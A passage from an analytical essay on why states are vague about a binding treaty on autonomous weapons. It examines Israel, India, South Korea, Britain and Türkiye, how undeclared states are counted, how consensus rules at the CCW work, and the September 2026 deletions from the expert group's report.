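Israel considers existing law sufficient, so its early abstentions in the General Assembly did not reflect an unclear position on new rules. It is a leading developer of autonomous weapons, and its motive is probably similar to the American one. Its move to voting no may have followed the American one, since a state that depends on American support presumably finds it easier to vote no with the United States than with only Russia and North Korea. This is an inference from the timing, and Israel may have had its own objections to the new text.

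Israel is clearer about its view of the law than about its weapons. For example, it is still not publicly clear how much humans decide when its army uses Lavender.

India's motives are the hardest to establish. In early 2023 Bode and colleagues counted India, Russia, Israel and the United States among the few states that opposed any new measure in Geneva. India's votes in New York have softened since 2023, but they do not show whether it wants the weapons for itself or doubts that its rivals would comply.

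India could have two motives for avoiding a binding treaty. It has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, so it could lose a great deal if it complied and either of them cheated. It might also want autonomous weapons to patrol those borders with fewer soldiers. India's response to a proposed treaty with strong checks would help to distinguish these motives. If India feared cheating, it should find such a treaty more attractive than one without checks, unless it also feared what Chinese or Pakistani inspectors would see. If it mainly wanted the weapons, stronger checks would make the treaty less attractive.

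## Why do middle powers hold back?

Some middle powers do not hold back. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that the CCW negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons. They wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft in time for that year's annual meeting, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). The United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Australia and Poland have comparable weight, but none has asked for a treaty.

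Automated Decision Research counted who spoke at the GGE's March 2026 session and found Australia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Japan and Türkiye among the 26 most active states. Of those 26, it lists 13 that support a binding instrument, eight that do not and five that have never declared a position, so lack of expertise doesn't explain the difference.

### Two lists with no name in common

In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a treaty, names the 42 states that backed negotiating from the rolling text in September 2025. Sixteen of them are NATO members, half of the alliance.

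The same year, eleven other states submitted draft articles on "prohibitions and other regulatory measures", based on humanitarian law. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the sponsors as Australia, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. No state is on both lists. In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of 44 states supporting the same call, but none of the eleven had joined.

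A government that has co-written draft articles has a view on which weapons to prohibit. But if the prohibitions follow from existing law, it can support them without saying whether it would accept a treaty. The seven states that proposed a protocol, by contrast, specified the legal form and the timetable but left the prohibitions to the negotiators.

The September 2025 statement was easy to sign because it called only for "an instrument", which could be non-binding. Not signing it is therefore fairly strong, though not conclusive, evidence of reluctance. The Netherlands favours a two-tier approach but did not sign, probably because its ambassador was chairing the group.

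The table shows the two lists alongside three facts that might explain them. The export figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| State | Signed the call to negotiate, 2025 | Sponsored the draft articles, 2025 | Relies on American nuclear weapons | Borders Russia or North Korea | Top ten arms exporter, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Yes | No | No | No | No |
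| Brazil | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ireland | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Mexico | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Belgium | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Norway | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finland | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | No | Has its own | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Has its own | No | Yes |
| South Korea | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
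| Japan | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Australia | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Poland | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Türkiye | No | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the three facts separates the states that signed from those that did not. Every state in the table that held back has nuclear weapons or an ally's promise to use them on its behalf, but so do Belgium, Norway, Finland, Germany and France. The fifteen states were chosen because their positions are interesting, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

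### A threatening neighbour

Middle powers' positions depend partly on how far they are from likely wars. Hoppenbrouwers (2024), in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, compared developing countries' positions and found that their geopolitical situation mattered more than their shared status as the Global South. Brazil and Mexico, which are far from the places where armies may use autonomous weapons, have joined smaller states in criticising the weapons. Middle-sized states nearer to conflicts, for instance in the Middle East, tend to be less critical because they want to acquire them.

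Habit also matters. Creutz credits Austria with a long tradition of disarmament. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the 2016 General Assembly resolution that opened negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so these governments have already shown they will make law without the major powers.

A dangerous neighbour can also make a government want rules. Pakistan signed the call to negotiate in 2025 and supports legal restrictions, but it told the GGE in 2023 that humanitarian measures could not replace recommendations on security. It is also setting aside money for military AI. In Hoppenbrouwers's reading, Pakistan worries about escalation and would like a binding instrument, but if there is none it prefers to match India's weapons. This is ordinary bargaining, since Pakistan has made both its preference and its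 alternative clear.

Living next to Russia has made Poland and the Baltic states cautious about binding rules. Creutz thinks they abstained on the General Assembly's resolutions probably to keep all options open in responding to Russian threats, and she reports that Estonia objects to a treaty. Governments that doubt Russia would comply have little reason to bind themselves. The three Baltic states stopped abstaining in 2025, but they sponsored the draft articles that year, so they were still cautious about binding rules.

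### Leaving the landmine treaty

The same governments had already applied this reasoning to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which bars its members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces should be free to choose new weapons to defend the border. Finland announced in April that it also planned to leave. The five withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

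Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a withdrawal takes effect only after the end of any armed conflict the departing state is fighting. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

The United Kingdom (2025), which remains a member of the Ottawa mine ban treaty, observed in a November working paper that the CCW's protocol on mines had become more relevant because it would soon be the only mine treaty binding some states. That protocol restricts anti-personnel mines but does not ban them.

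The withdrawals suggest that these governments take binding rules seriously. They gave six months' public notice when they could have laid mines in secret or reinterpreted the text. A government that follows the rules this closely has good reason to be careful about what it signs. Leaving is also more awkward than never joining, because the Mine Ban Treaty requires a departing state to explain its reasons in full, while a state that stays out doesn't have to explain itself. The four countries whose defence ministers made the March recommendation all sponsored the 2025 draft articles.

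Fear of Russia seems to make governments wary of binding themselves, but it does not always stop them from backing talks. Finland signed the call to negotiate on autonomous weapons in September 2025, two months after giving formal notice that it was leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. The two decisions are compatible, since agreeing to negotiate an unspecified instrument does not require giving up any weapon. Creutz notes that Finland has not made clear whether it would accept a treaty on autonomous weapons, though it supports the two-tier approach. Norway, which also borders Russia, signed the call and stayed in the mine treaty.

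### What allies will and won't do for Washington

Alliances probably explain many of the abstentions on AI in nuclear command in 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that some "nuclear-supported allies" of the nuclear-armed states abstained or voted no.

Japan explained its abstention by saying it had considered the balance between the opportunities and risks of AI, according to Transcend Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*, a repost of a report by the broadcaster NHK. Britain, France and the United States gave a stronger version of this objection when they voted no.

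Japan may simply agree with its allies about AI, but it more likely wanted to avoid offending either its voters or the United States, neither of which it mentioned in its stated reason. A Japanese government could hardly vote against human control of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence. If balance had been its only worry, it could have voted yes and put its reservation on record, as India did on the autonomous weapons resolution the same autumn. India's delegate explained that it had voted in favour but abstained on a paragraph about human rights law, according to UN Transcripts.

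Allies that build weapons together have a more practical reason to keep the same rules. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly develop AI and autonomous systems under the AUKUS pact, and in 2023 they tested a shared drone swarm in England. All three sponsored the draft articles. If Australia joined a treaty that the United States rejected, it would have to check every joint project against rules its partner did not accept.

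This influence has clear limits. When the United States voted against the autonomous weapons resolution in 2025, none of the six hesitant states followed it. Belgium hosts NATO's headquarters and, according to many independent researchers, American nuclear bombs, yet it was one of the seven states that proposed a protocol.

In the long argument over definitions, the hesitant allies agree with Washington's rivals as well as with Washington. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine want to keep the word "lethal" in the name of the weapons, along with China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand are among those that would drop it. Keeping the word could leave out weapons built to destroy equipment rather than people. China, Russia and the United States are not allies, but they share an interest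 in keeping the subject narrow. South Korea and Ukraine, which also develop such weapons, may be acting on the same interest rather than protecting an alliance.

### Türkiye and the drone trade

Türkiye is the clearest case of a middle power with an industry to protect, and it states its position openly. Hoppenbrouwers cites its general statement to the GGE in March 2024 as evidence that it opposes developing new international law on autonomous weapons. Türkiye also argued that AI could improve decisions in war. Two Turkish companies, STM and Baykar, make military drones. STM makes the Kargu, and Baykar has sold armed drones to more than thirty countries. A strict rule on human control could affect products that these firms already sell.

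Türkiye has not said that it holds back because of exports. It also borders Syria, Iraq and Iran and has fought Kurdish armed groups for decades, so its army has its own uses for the weapons. Both exports and security give it reason to hold back, and the public record does not show how much each matters.

Türkiye's abstentions in New York are best read as a quiet form of the same refusal. At the First Committee meeting of 6 November 2025, its delegate explained in some detail why Türkiye would abstain on two paragraphs about observers at another disarmament body. When he abstained on autonomous weapons an hour later, he did not take the floor, as Türkiye had already told the GGE it wanted no new law and had little to add. Of the states that abstained, only China, Israel and India spoke after the vote.

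Having an arms industry can't be the general explanation for why middle powers hold back. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were all among the ten largest arms exporters in 2020–24, and all four signed the call to negotiate. France exported more than the United Kingdom and South Korea combined. But these totals are mostly aircraft, ships and missiles, so they are a poor measure of how much each country earns from autonomous systems. The commercial motive for holding back is probably strongest where drones are the most successful arms export, as they are in Türkiye.

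### South Korea, host of the voluntary talks

South Korea has all the motives for holding back. It depends on American protection, exports arms on a large scale, faces North Korea across a fortified border, and has made itself a broker in diplomacy on military AI. It co-founded the REAIM summits and, with the Netherlands, proposed the General Assembly's resolution on military AI.

The United States turned against that resolution in 2025, saying it risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, according to Reaching Critical Will. South Korea, a US ally, proposed the resolution anyway, but the text called for no more than informal talks.

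In Geneva, South Korea has stayed closer to Washington. It sponsored the draft articles, wanted to keep the word "lethal", and signed neither of the 2025 calls to negotiate. By the morning of 4 September 2026, the last day of the GGE's final session, only South Korea, Russia and the United States had spoken ten or more times. At the November review conference, South Korea resisted a binding law and argued for a non-binding agreement, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting.

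Middle powers hold back partly because they want to act as brokers. A government that hosts voluntary summits has an interest in voluntary rules, and it needs the big military powers to attend. A demand for a treaty might have kept the United States away. But a state can take a clear position and still be a broker. Brazil wrote the joint statement that 42 states signed and is also one of the seven that want a protocol. In 2026 a Swiss ambassador presided over the review conference and a Peruvian one drafted its proposed mandate, though both countries had signed the call to negotiate.

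North Korea better explains South Korea's resistance to a treaty. North Korea is not a party to the CCW, so a new protocol would bind South Korea but not its main adversary. South Korea has also long stayed out of weapons bans. It never joined the Mine Ban Treaty because it relies on mines to defend the border. In 1997 the United States asked negotiators for an exception covering the Korean peninsula, and stayed out of the treaty when they refused. Creutz names South Korea, with Israel, as a heavy investor in autonomous weapons, and a Samsung subsidiary built one of the sentry guns that worried campaigners in 2012.

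South Korea seems to be refusing binding rules while sincerely interested in softer ones, rather than being strategically ambiguous. It has been precise about definitions and has readily supported voluntary texts. It has not said whether it would accept a binding text if North Korea joined, so it is unclear how much of its resistance is due to North Korea.

### The United Kingdom, which praises the forum

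Britain has no border threat like South Korea's to justify holding back, and its record is harder to interpret. In 2018 its government openly rejected a ban. In September 2024 Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, told the General Assembly that armies were deploying AI "without agreed rules" and promised that the United Kingdom would lead again. The following month, when ministers were asked directly whether they supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, a defence minister cited the GGE's mandate and said that Britain was "working constructively and proactively to fulfil that mandate".

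In May 2025, when the General Assembly held consultations in New York, Britain helped lead a joint statement that called the CCW the best chance of progress. Article 36 thinks its real purpose was to stop states from discussing the subject outside Geneva. That September, 42 states announced in Geneva that they were ready to negotiate there, but Britain did not join them.

The United Kingdom partly explained its position two months later, in a November 2025 working paper. It complained that the CCW's annual meeting had been limited to procedure. It reported a "significant step change" in the quality of the GGE's discussions and called the rolling text the group's best opportunity to fulfil its mandate. But it wanted to use the text as a basis for "further discussions and deliberations", and did not mention negotiations. It ended by promising to work "constructively and proactively" on the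 mandate, the same words the minister had used thirteen months earlier.

Britain's behaviour comes close to strategic ambiguity. It has sent diplomats to the talks for more than a decade and had just co-written a set of draft articles, so it could have stated a position. Asked directly about a treaty, it gave an answer about procedure, and it later repeated the same wording unprompted. It did not say what would make it ready to negotiate. Its repeated praise for the forum also gave it a reason to oppose talks elsewhere without saying what it wanted from the talks in Geneva.

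Article 36 offers a less flattering explanation, blaming a lack of political direction and the anxiety of officials. If ministers had never decided on a policy, officials would naturally repeat a safe sentence. The New York statement counts against this, since a government seldom organises other countries without a policy of its own. Still, officials could have had firm instructions about the forum but none about the treaty.

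Britain's motives also have to be inferred. Its closeness to the United States is the most plausible of the four explanations, given the draft articles and the joint weapons projects. Britain does not oppose all binding rules on weapons, since in the same 2025 paper it promised to keep urging other states to join the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. But those weapons were marginal to its forces when it gave them up, and autonomous weapons may be more important to them.

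An open refusal would also be unpopular at home. Løvold reported that 94 per cent of British respondents to a survey published in October 2026 supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. That figure may be too high, because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, commissioned the poll, and people tend to agree with proposals to control frightening things. Even if true support is well below 94 per cent, a minister would gain little by telling voters that Britain opposed a treaty.

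### Britain, France and Germany in November 2026

Accounts seem to conflict on where the United Kingdom, France and Germany stood at the review conference. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that European and NATO states, along with Ukraine, China and Iran, said they supported or were open to a new protocol. The same report named the three countries, with South Korea, Japan and Türkiye, among those that resisted a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement.

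The texts the three governments signed before the conference largely resolve this, because a state can back negotiations without backing a treaty. France and Germany signed both 2025 calls to negotiate, neither of which required a binding instrument. Creutz describes both countries as pushing hard for regulation alongside Austria. They also favour the two-tier approach, which does not depend on a treaty, and in 2017 they had already proposed a political declaration to the GGE rather than a treaty. This record would be consistent with a preference for a non-binding text in November 2026, and also with willingness to accept a protocol if everyone else did.

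Britain had signed neither of the 2025 texts and in its own paper had asked only for more discussion, so its reported resistance in November is the least surprising of the three. The only evidence that France and Germany resisted is the Guardian's report, and the texts they signed don't show whether they would have refused a binding protocol or merely preferred something else.

The conference never made middle powers choose between binding and non-binding rules. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how, on the final night, a proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" and then "an instrument", the term used in a text that France and Germany had signed a year earlier.

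## How much of the silence is not strategic?

Britain, South Korea and Türkiye have enough people following the talks that understaffing cannot explain any vagueness on their part. Most governments lack that capacity. Many have one diplomat in Geneva for all disarmament business, and some have no mission there. The simplest explanation other than strategic ambiguity is that many unclear states have no settled position, or too few people to form one.

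### What the tracker counts

Stop Killer Robots, the campaign for a treaty, created Automated Decision Research in 2021, and the team tracks which states support a binding instrument, according to the campaign's *research and monitoring* page. *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, reports that in April 2025 the team listed 129 of 195 countries in favour, 12 opposed and 54 undecided. By September 2026 the number in favour had risen to 130.

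Automated Decision Research counts every state that has expressed "general support" for a treaty since monitoring began, so its total could still include governments whose support has since weakened. But it does not count a state as a supporter merely for wanting to negotiate from the rolling text.

Statements by groups of states also count. When the African Group backed negotiations from the rolling text in March 2026, Automated Decision Research credited its members with that position, which helps explain why 26 countries joined that list in one session. The larger count probably works similarly, since much of the regional support that *The Political Landscape* describes comes from joint texts, such as the communiqués that Latin American and Caribbean states adopted in 2023 and West African states in 2024.

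A group statement is weak evidence of what any one member thinks. In 2019 Indonesia, speaking for the 125 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, urged states to pursue a binding instrument. Three of those members, India, Belarus and North Korea, are among the 12 opponents. The African Group called for a treaty in 2018, yet Mali and Niger voted in committee against the first General Assembly resolution in 2023, and Burundi voted against the 2025 one. None of these three African states is on the list of opponents.

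The list of opponents probably leaves out some refusals too. It names Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not Türkiye, which told the GGE in 2024 that it did not want new law.

"Undecided" is also a misleading label for the remaining states, since a government can decide without telling anyone. Britain and China, the two states with the strongest signs of strategic ambiguity, are not clearly in that group. Britain is among the opponents, and *The Political Landscape* quotes China in its survey of support for regulation.

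### Who speaks, and who has declared

The table compares the tracker's totals with the 26 states that spoke at least five times at the GGE's March 2026 session. Its figure of 53 undeclared states is based on the assumption that the number of opponents had not changed since April 2025.

| Position on a binding instrument | States | Spoke five or more times | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 130 | 13 | 10% |
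| Opposed | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| Undeclared | 53 | 5 | 9% |

Open opponents talk a great deal. Supporters and undeclared states are about equally quiet, so saying little in Geneva does not suggest that a government is hiding its view. In many cases, a quiet supporter may differ from a quiet undeclared state only in belonging to a regional group that issued a statement.

Forty-nine countries spoke in March, 23 of them fewer than five times. Even if all 23 were undeclared, at least 25 of the 53 undeclared states said nothing during the session. The number is almost certainly higher, because some of the 23 must have been supporters.

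Some states are silent because they don't attend. The New York consultations of May 2025 were partly for delegations with nobody at the Geneva talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025). At least 96 states took part, almost twice the number that spoke in Geneva ten months later. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the New York agenda was broader, but a gap that large suggests many states will join the discussion when it takes place where they already have staff.

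Lack of capacity does not explain the silence of the five active but undeclared states, since a delegation that can speak five times on a technical draft can also state a position on a treaty. Automated Decision Research does not name the five, but Canada is very probably one. *The Political Landscape* notes that Canada had not declared its position by April 2025, even though Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, had told his foreign minister in 2019 to promote efforts to ban the weapons. Canada then co-sponsored the 2025 draft articles with the United States. It may have changed its mind, decided not to oppose an ally, or never settled the question.

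France may be another of the five, because in 2023 it said it was ready to negotiate without defining the final instrument. That is closer to bargaining than to strategic ambiguity, since France says openly which question it is leaving for later. If Türkiye is a third, at least one "undeclared" state is refusing. Showing that a state has the capacity to take a position rules out only one non-strategic explanation for its silence.

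China is not on Automated Decision Research's list of active states, though the list has 25 names and should have 26. Unless China is the missing name, it spoke fewer than five times. China has submitted its own papers on definitions since 2018, so it does not lack the staff to say more.

### When ministries disagree

A well-staffed government can still have no position if its ministries want different things. Some of the people Blanchard and Goussac interviewed in confidence said that the national position tends to put humanitarian concerns first where the foreign ministry leads, and the weapons' military usefulness first where the defence ministry leads. Armed forces may also resist a rule because they expect trouble in applying it at home.

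When two ministries are deadlocked over their country's position, its ambassador has to repeat whatever wording both will accept. This sounds the same to other delegations as vagueness ordered by the government.

Some governments have taken a public position, usually because a parliament or a coalition partner forced them to. The Dutch parliament called for binding international rules in 2019, and in 2022 the foreign and defence ministers jointly reaffirmed to parliament that they were working towards a ban through a CCW protocol. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement promised to work for an international ban on weapons that operate entirely without human control. That coalition has since fallen, and in November 2026 Germany reportedly preferred a non-binding text, so a position taken this way may last only as long as the government that took it.

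According to Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees, governments have considerations they rarely voice in the meetings, including how much a rule would prohibit, whether it would change what armies do, which powers would have to join, and whether a modest text now would help or block a stronger one later.

Blanchard and Goussac suggest several reasons for this reticence, including short speaking times, the confidentiality of national policymaking, and omissions that may be deliberate or unintentional. Only the deliberate omissions could be strategic ambiguity, and the study does not estimate how common they are. Anonymity let diplomats speak frankly, but readers cannot match any remark to a country. Some governments may be willing to go further than they have said, while others may have private objections that would make agreement harder.

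Some of the silence before November 2026 is due to timing. Interviewees disagreed about when to act. Some feared that early rules would miss the most common uses of the weapons, and some thought that only a shocking incident would move the GGE to act. But they agreed that choosing the next step before the group's mandate ended in 2026 would be wrong, because it would prejudge the group's work. A government with a firm view could sincerely keep quiet for that reason.

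The deadline has now passed, but the new mandate lets governments give the same reason for staying silent until 2028. A government that was only waiting for the GGE's final report could now say what it thinks of that report. If it again says it must not prejudge the group, strategic ambiguity becomes a more likely explanation.

### One diplomat for every weapon

In 2023, Bhila interviewed ten diplomats from small states in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East for *Strained missions* (2024). Each was the only person handling disarmament at their country's Geneva mission. Bhila also watched GGE sessions from 2022 onwards and reviewed recordings going back to 2017.

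For a single session, a delegation has to read earlier reports, analyse other states' proposals, write its own statements and respond to others, often while another disarmament meeting is taking place. One of the ten, a small-state diplomat who was reading the whole GGE report, recalled a delegate from an arms-producing country asking which paragraph the diplomat was responsible for. The delegate assumed that every country had a team of lawyers and engineers to divide the text among.

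Most of these governments had no policy on emerging technologies for their diplomats to apply, so the diplomats had to become the experts and then persuade their capitals that the subject was worth pursuing. Speaking without approval is risky. An African diplomat in New York who raised gender inequality in disarmament received a strong warning from home for introducing ideas the capital had not discussed.

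Autonomous weapons also compete for attention with more pressing subjects. Three interviewees used the phrase "bread and butter" for their governments' priorities, such as debt, terrorism and underdevelopment. Another said their country concentrated on nuclear disarmament and found it "far-fetched" even to think about autonomous weapons. The First Committee alone considers about 70 resolutions a year, so a small foreign ministry has to choose which ones to work on. One diplomat gave the example of Barbados, which engages strongly on climate change and stays out of other negotiations.

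None of this is strategic ambiguity, but Bhila also found that some states chose to stay silent. At one GGE session, a diplomat from a small state said the delegation had thoughts on the subject but was waiting to hear from its partners. Bhila took this to mean that it would not take a position until China and Russia had made theirs clear. Chinese ambiguity can therefore spread to states that wait for Beijing before taking a position. Some interviewees also said that small states drop points about autonomous weapons in exchange for support in talks on trade and development. If such a state also hides its view of a treaty, it is being strategically ambiguous, although for a gain unrelated to weapons.

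Lack of staff can't be the whole explanation, because some tiny delegations are among the clearest about their positions. Palestine's consisted of one woman, who submitted a working paper and debated the American delegation well enough that it sought informal meetings with her. Costa Rica has no army and depends on international law for its security, so it already had a reason to want strict rules when the subject came up. In 2020 it joined Panama and the Philippines in writing shared proposals. By 2024 the group had 15 members and had pooled their diplomats' knowledge to draft a protocol.

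Understaffing is a good explanation for a government's silence about details such as definitions, which take lawyers and engineers to propose. It is a weaker explanation for silence about whether the government would accept a binding treaty, because stating that position takes one sentence. That silence probably has more to do with low priority and caution about powerful partners.

Bhila's sample leaves out richer countries and states with no mission in Geneva, which presumably have the least capacity. Bhila does not claim that it represents every small state. Ten interviews can show that these pressures exist, but not how many governments feel each one.

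### An estimate

The 53 undeclared states can be divided only roughly into strategic and non-strategic ones. At least eight probably had the capacity to state a clear position. Five of these spoke repeatedly in March 2026, and the other three, Czechia, Latvia and Lithuania, co-sponsored the 2025 draft articles but do not appear on the list of opponents or among the active states that Automated Decision Research names. Some of the eight are probably refusing, bargaining or divided at home, so perhaps two to five are vague on purpose.

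For the other 45 or so states, the best clue is Bhila's report that "some" interviewees described trading silence for support, which means at least two in ten. That rate is probably too high for the whole group, because a state with nobody in the room has less silence to trade. Staying quiet on particular points is also not the same as hiding a view on a treaty. It seems reasonable to estimate that between one in ten and one in five of these states are silent for strategic reasons.

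| Undeclared states | Number | Probably vague on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke often in March 2026 or co-sponsored the draft articles | About 8 | 2–5 |
| All others | About 45 | 5–9 |
| Total | 53 | 7–14 |

On these figures, between an eighth and a quarter of the undeclared states are strategically ambiguous. The rate for the 45 is the least certain figure. If two in five of them were hiding a position, the total would rise to as many as 23, still less than half of the undeclared states. China and Britain, which are not counted as undeclared, would add two more. Some of the 130 supporters may also have no considered position, if they were counted only because of a group statement.

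At the mid-point of the November 2026 review conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported fewer supporters than the tracker's 130. This doesn't mean any country changed sides, because 67 of the tracker's 195 countries are outside the CCW.

CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the conference's inconclusive result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. These states are all open opponents, so the undeclared majority did not cause the result. If Bhila's reading is right, though, a plain statement from Beijing or Moscow could prompt several small governments to declare their own positions.

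## How do the rules of each forum reward unclear positions?

In a CCW meeting, the chair counts a silent government as agreeing, whether it has no position or is hiding one. Silence has a different effect in other forums.

| Forum | Silence counts as | What stops a text |
|---|---|---|
| CCW and its GGE | Agreement | One objection from any of the 128 parties |
| UN General Assembly | Absence | At least as many votes against as in favour |
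| REAIM summits | No endorsement | Nothing, since each state decides only for itself |
| Conference requested under Article 8 of the CCW | No support | Fewer than 65 parties agreeing to hold it |

### One objection is enough

The GGE worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", in the words that open the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025. Any party could therefore hold up the whole text over one phrase. In practice a draft shrinks like this:

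1. The chair circulates a text that combines states' proposals.
2. A delegation objects to a phrase. The chair can reword it, delete it, or keep it and risk ending up with no text at all.
3. Other delegations that dislike the phrase say nothing, because one objection is enough.
4. Supporters of the phrase protest, but most of them would rather have a weaker text than none, so they seldom block it.
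5. The chair goes on to the next phrase, until nobody objects to what is left.

At step 3, a government can get what it wants without revealing that it wanted it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five governments would each gain 10 if a phrase were removed, and that any government that objects loses 1 through criticism. A government that objects is sure of 9, while one that waits gets 10 if another objects and nothing otherwise. If the five are alike and cannot coordinate, the two choices are equally good when each government objects 44 per cent of the time. The phrase is then removed 94 per cent of the time, although on average only about two of the five governments object.

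If one of the five does not mind criticism, it will always object, and the other four can keep quiet. Anyone counting objections would find one opponent instead of five.

The United States and Russia have come close to filling this role since 2025. In September 2026, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that India and Türkiye shared Washington's preference for something like guidelines over a treaty, but her diplomatic sources named only the United States and Russia as proposing late deletions (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). Two diplomats also told her that Washington had formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the draft. Their replies are not public, and under consensus the countries never had to disclose them.

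In the General Assembly, a state has to vote on a text that others wrote, and the UN publishes the result. The committee resolution of October 2026 went further than earlier ones by calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold reported. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no.

However, voting does not always reveal a government's real view. Five states cannot remove a phrase by voting against it when more than 160 are in favour. Voting no would draw criticism and gain them nothing, so an opponent that minds criticism does better to vote yes in New York and save its objection for Geneva. A majority vote forces a state to reveal its position only if the result is in doubt or the text would require the state to act.

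Consensus need not give every state a veto. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that in the CCW it has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible" (in Løvold 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). According to the same article, many other forums settle disputes over procedure by majority vote.

### What the GGE cut in September 2026

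On 3 September, with a day and a half left, Robert in den Bosch circulated a revised draft of the GGE's final report. He had deleted one paragraph after many attempts to rewrite it, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting where he explained the changes (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Some delegations refused the word "shall" because it is treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria's delegate, who regretted the deletion, said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things. The group had agreed not to prejudge the legal form of an instrument, but disagreement about that form still led to the paragraph's deletion.

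Eleven delegations had reacted by the time Canada finished speaking. South Korea, France and Canada could accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package. Brazil said further dilution would be untenable. Britain's delegate praised the text's balance but did not say whether Britain could accept it.

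The chair then moved the four paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that evening. On Friday evening he stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and sent delegates to another room. The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, although he later gave the date as the 4th.

The best account of that last day comes from the Washington Post, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary, says that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had to leave. The two delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many others. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese state agency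 Xinhua, adds that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. A diplomat working alone can't object to a change they can't follow, and the chair also counts that silence as agreement.

The table combines the Post's findings with a comparison by Human Rights Watch.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Report adopted on 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development of the weapons | Mentioned | Removed |
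| Law that applies | International law as a whole | International humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | States must consider it when using the weapons | Removed |
| Predictability and reliability | Required | Removed |
| Explainability and traceability (being able to find out how a system chose a target, and who is responsible) | Mentioned | Removed |
| Human review of targets that AI has identified | Required before an attack | Removed |
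| Characterization of an autonomous weapon | Included | Kept |
| Human control and judgement | Needed to comply with the law | Kept |
| Limits on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Included | Kept |

Human Rights Watch attributes the cuts to "certain states, including Russia and the United States", so others may have taken part, but neither account names a third state. The chair had already deleted the paragraph on manufacturing on Thursday, so not every change came on the last day. Neither government commented to the Post.

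Xinhua notes that some of the deleted provisions resemble the Pentagon's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which Donald Trump had ordered the department to revise. A government can rewrite its own directive whenever it likes, but it needs other states' agreement to change an international text. The United States may have objected less to the safeguards than to promising other states it would keep them.

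Switzerland and Brazil had said on Thursday that the draft could not be weakened much further. A day later they let a much weaker text through. This was reasonable, because without a report they would have had nothing to build on in November, and Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. But other delegations learned that their warnings were not serious.

Türkiye joined the consensus differently, by putting its own reading of the text on record, according to the United Nations transcript. Its delegate said that the word "must" reflected only duties that each state already had, and that references to human control did not require a person to direct the weapon constantly. She also restated Türkiye's view that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Austria had agreed to the same text, but within days its delegate called it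 vital that the elements in the text serve as the basis for a negotiating mandate, according to another United Nations transcript.

### Competing plans for the review conference

By the opening of the Seventh Review Conference on 16 November, the main plans for the GGE's next task were these:

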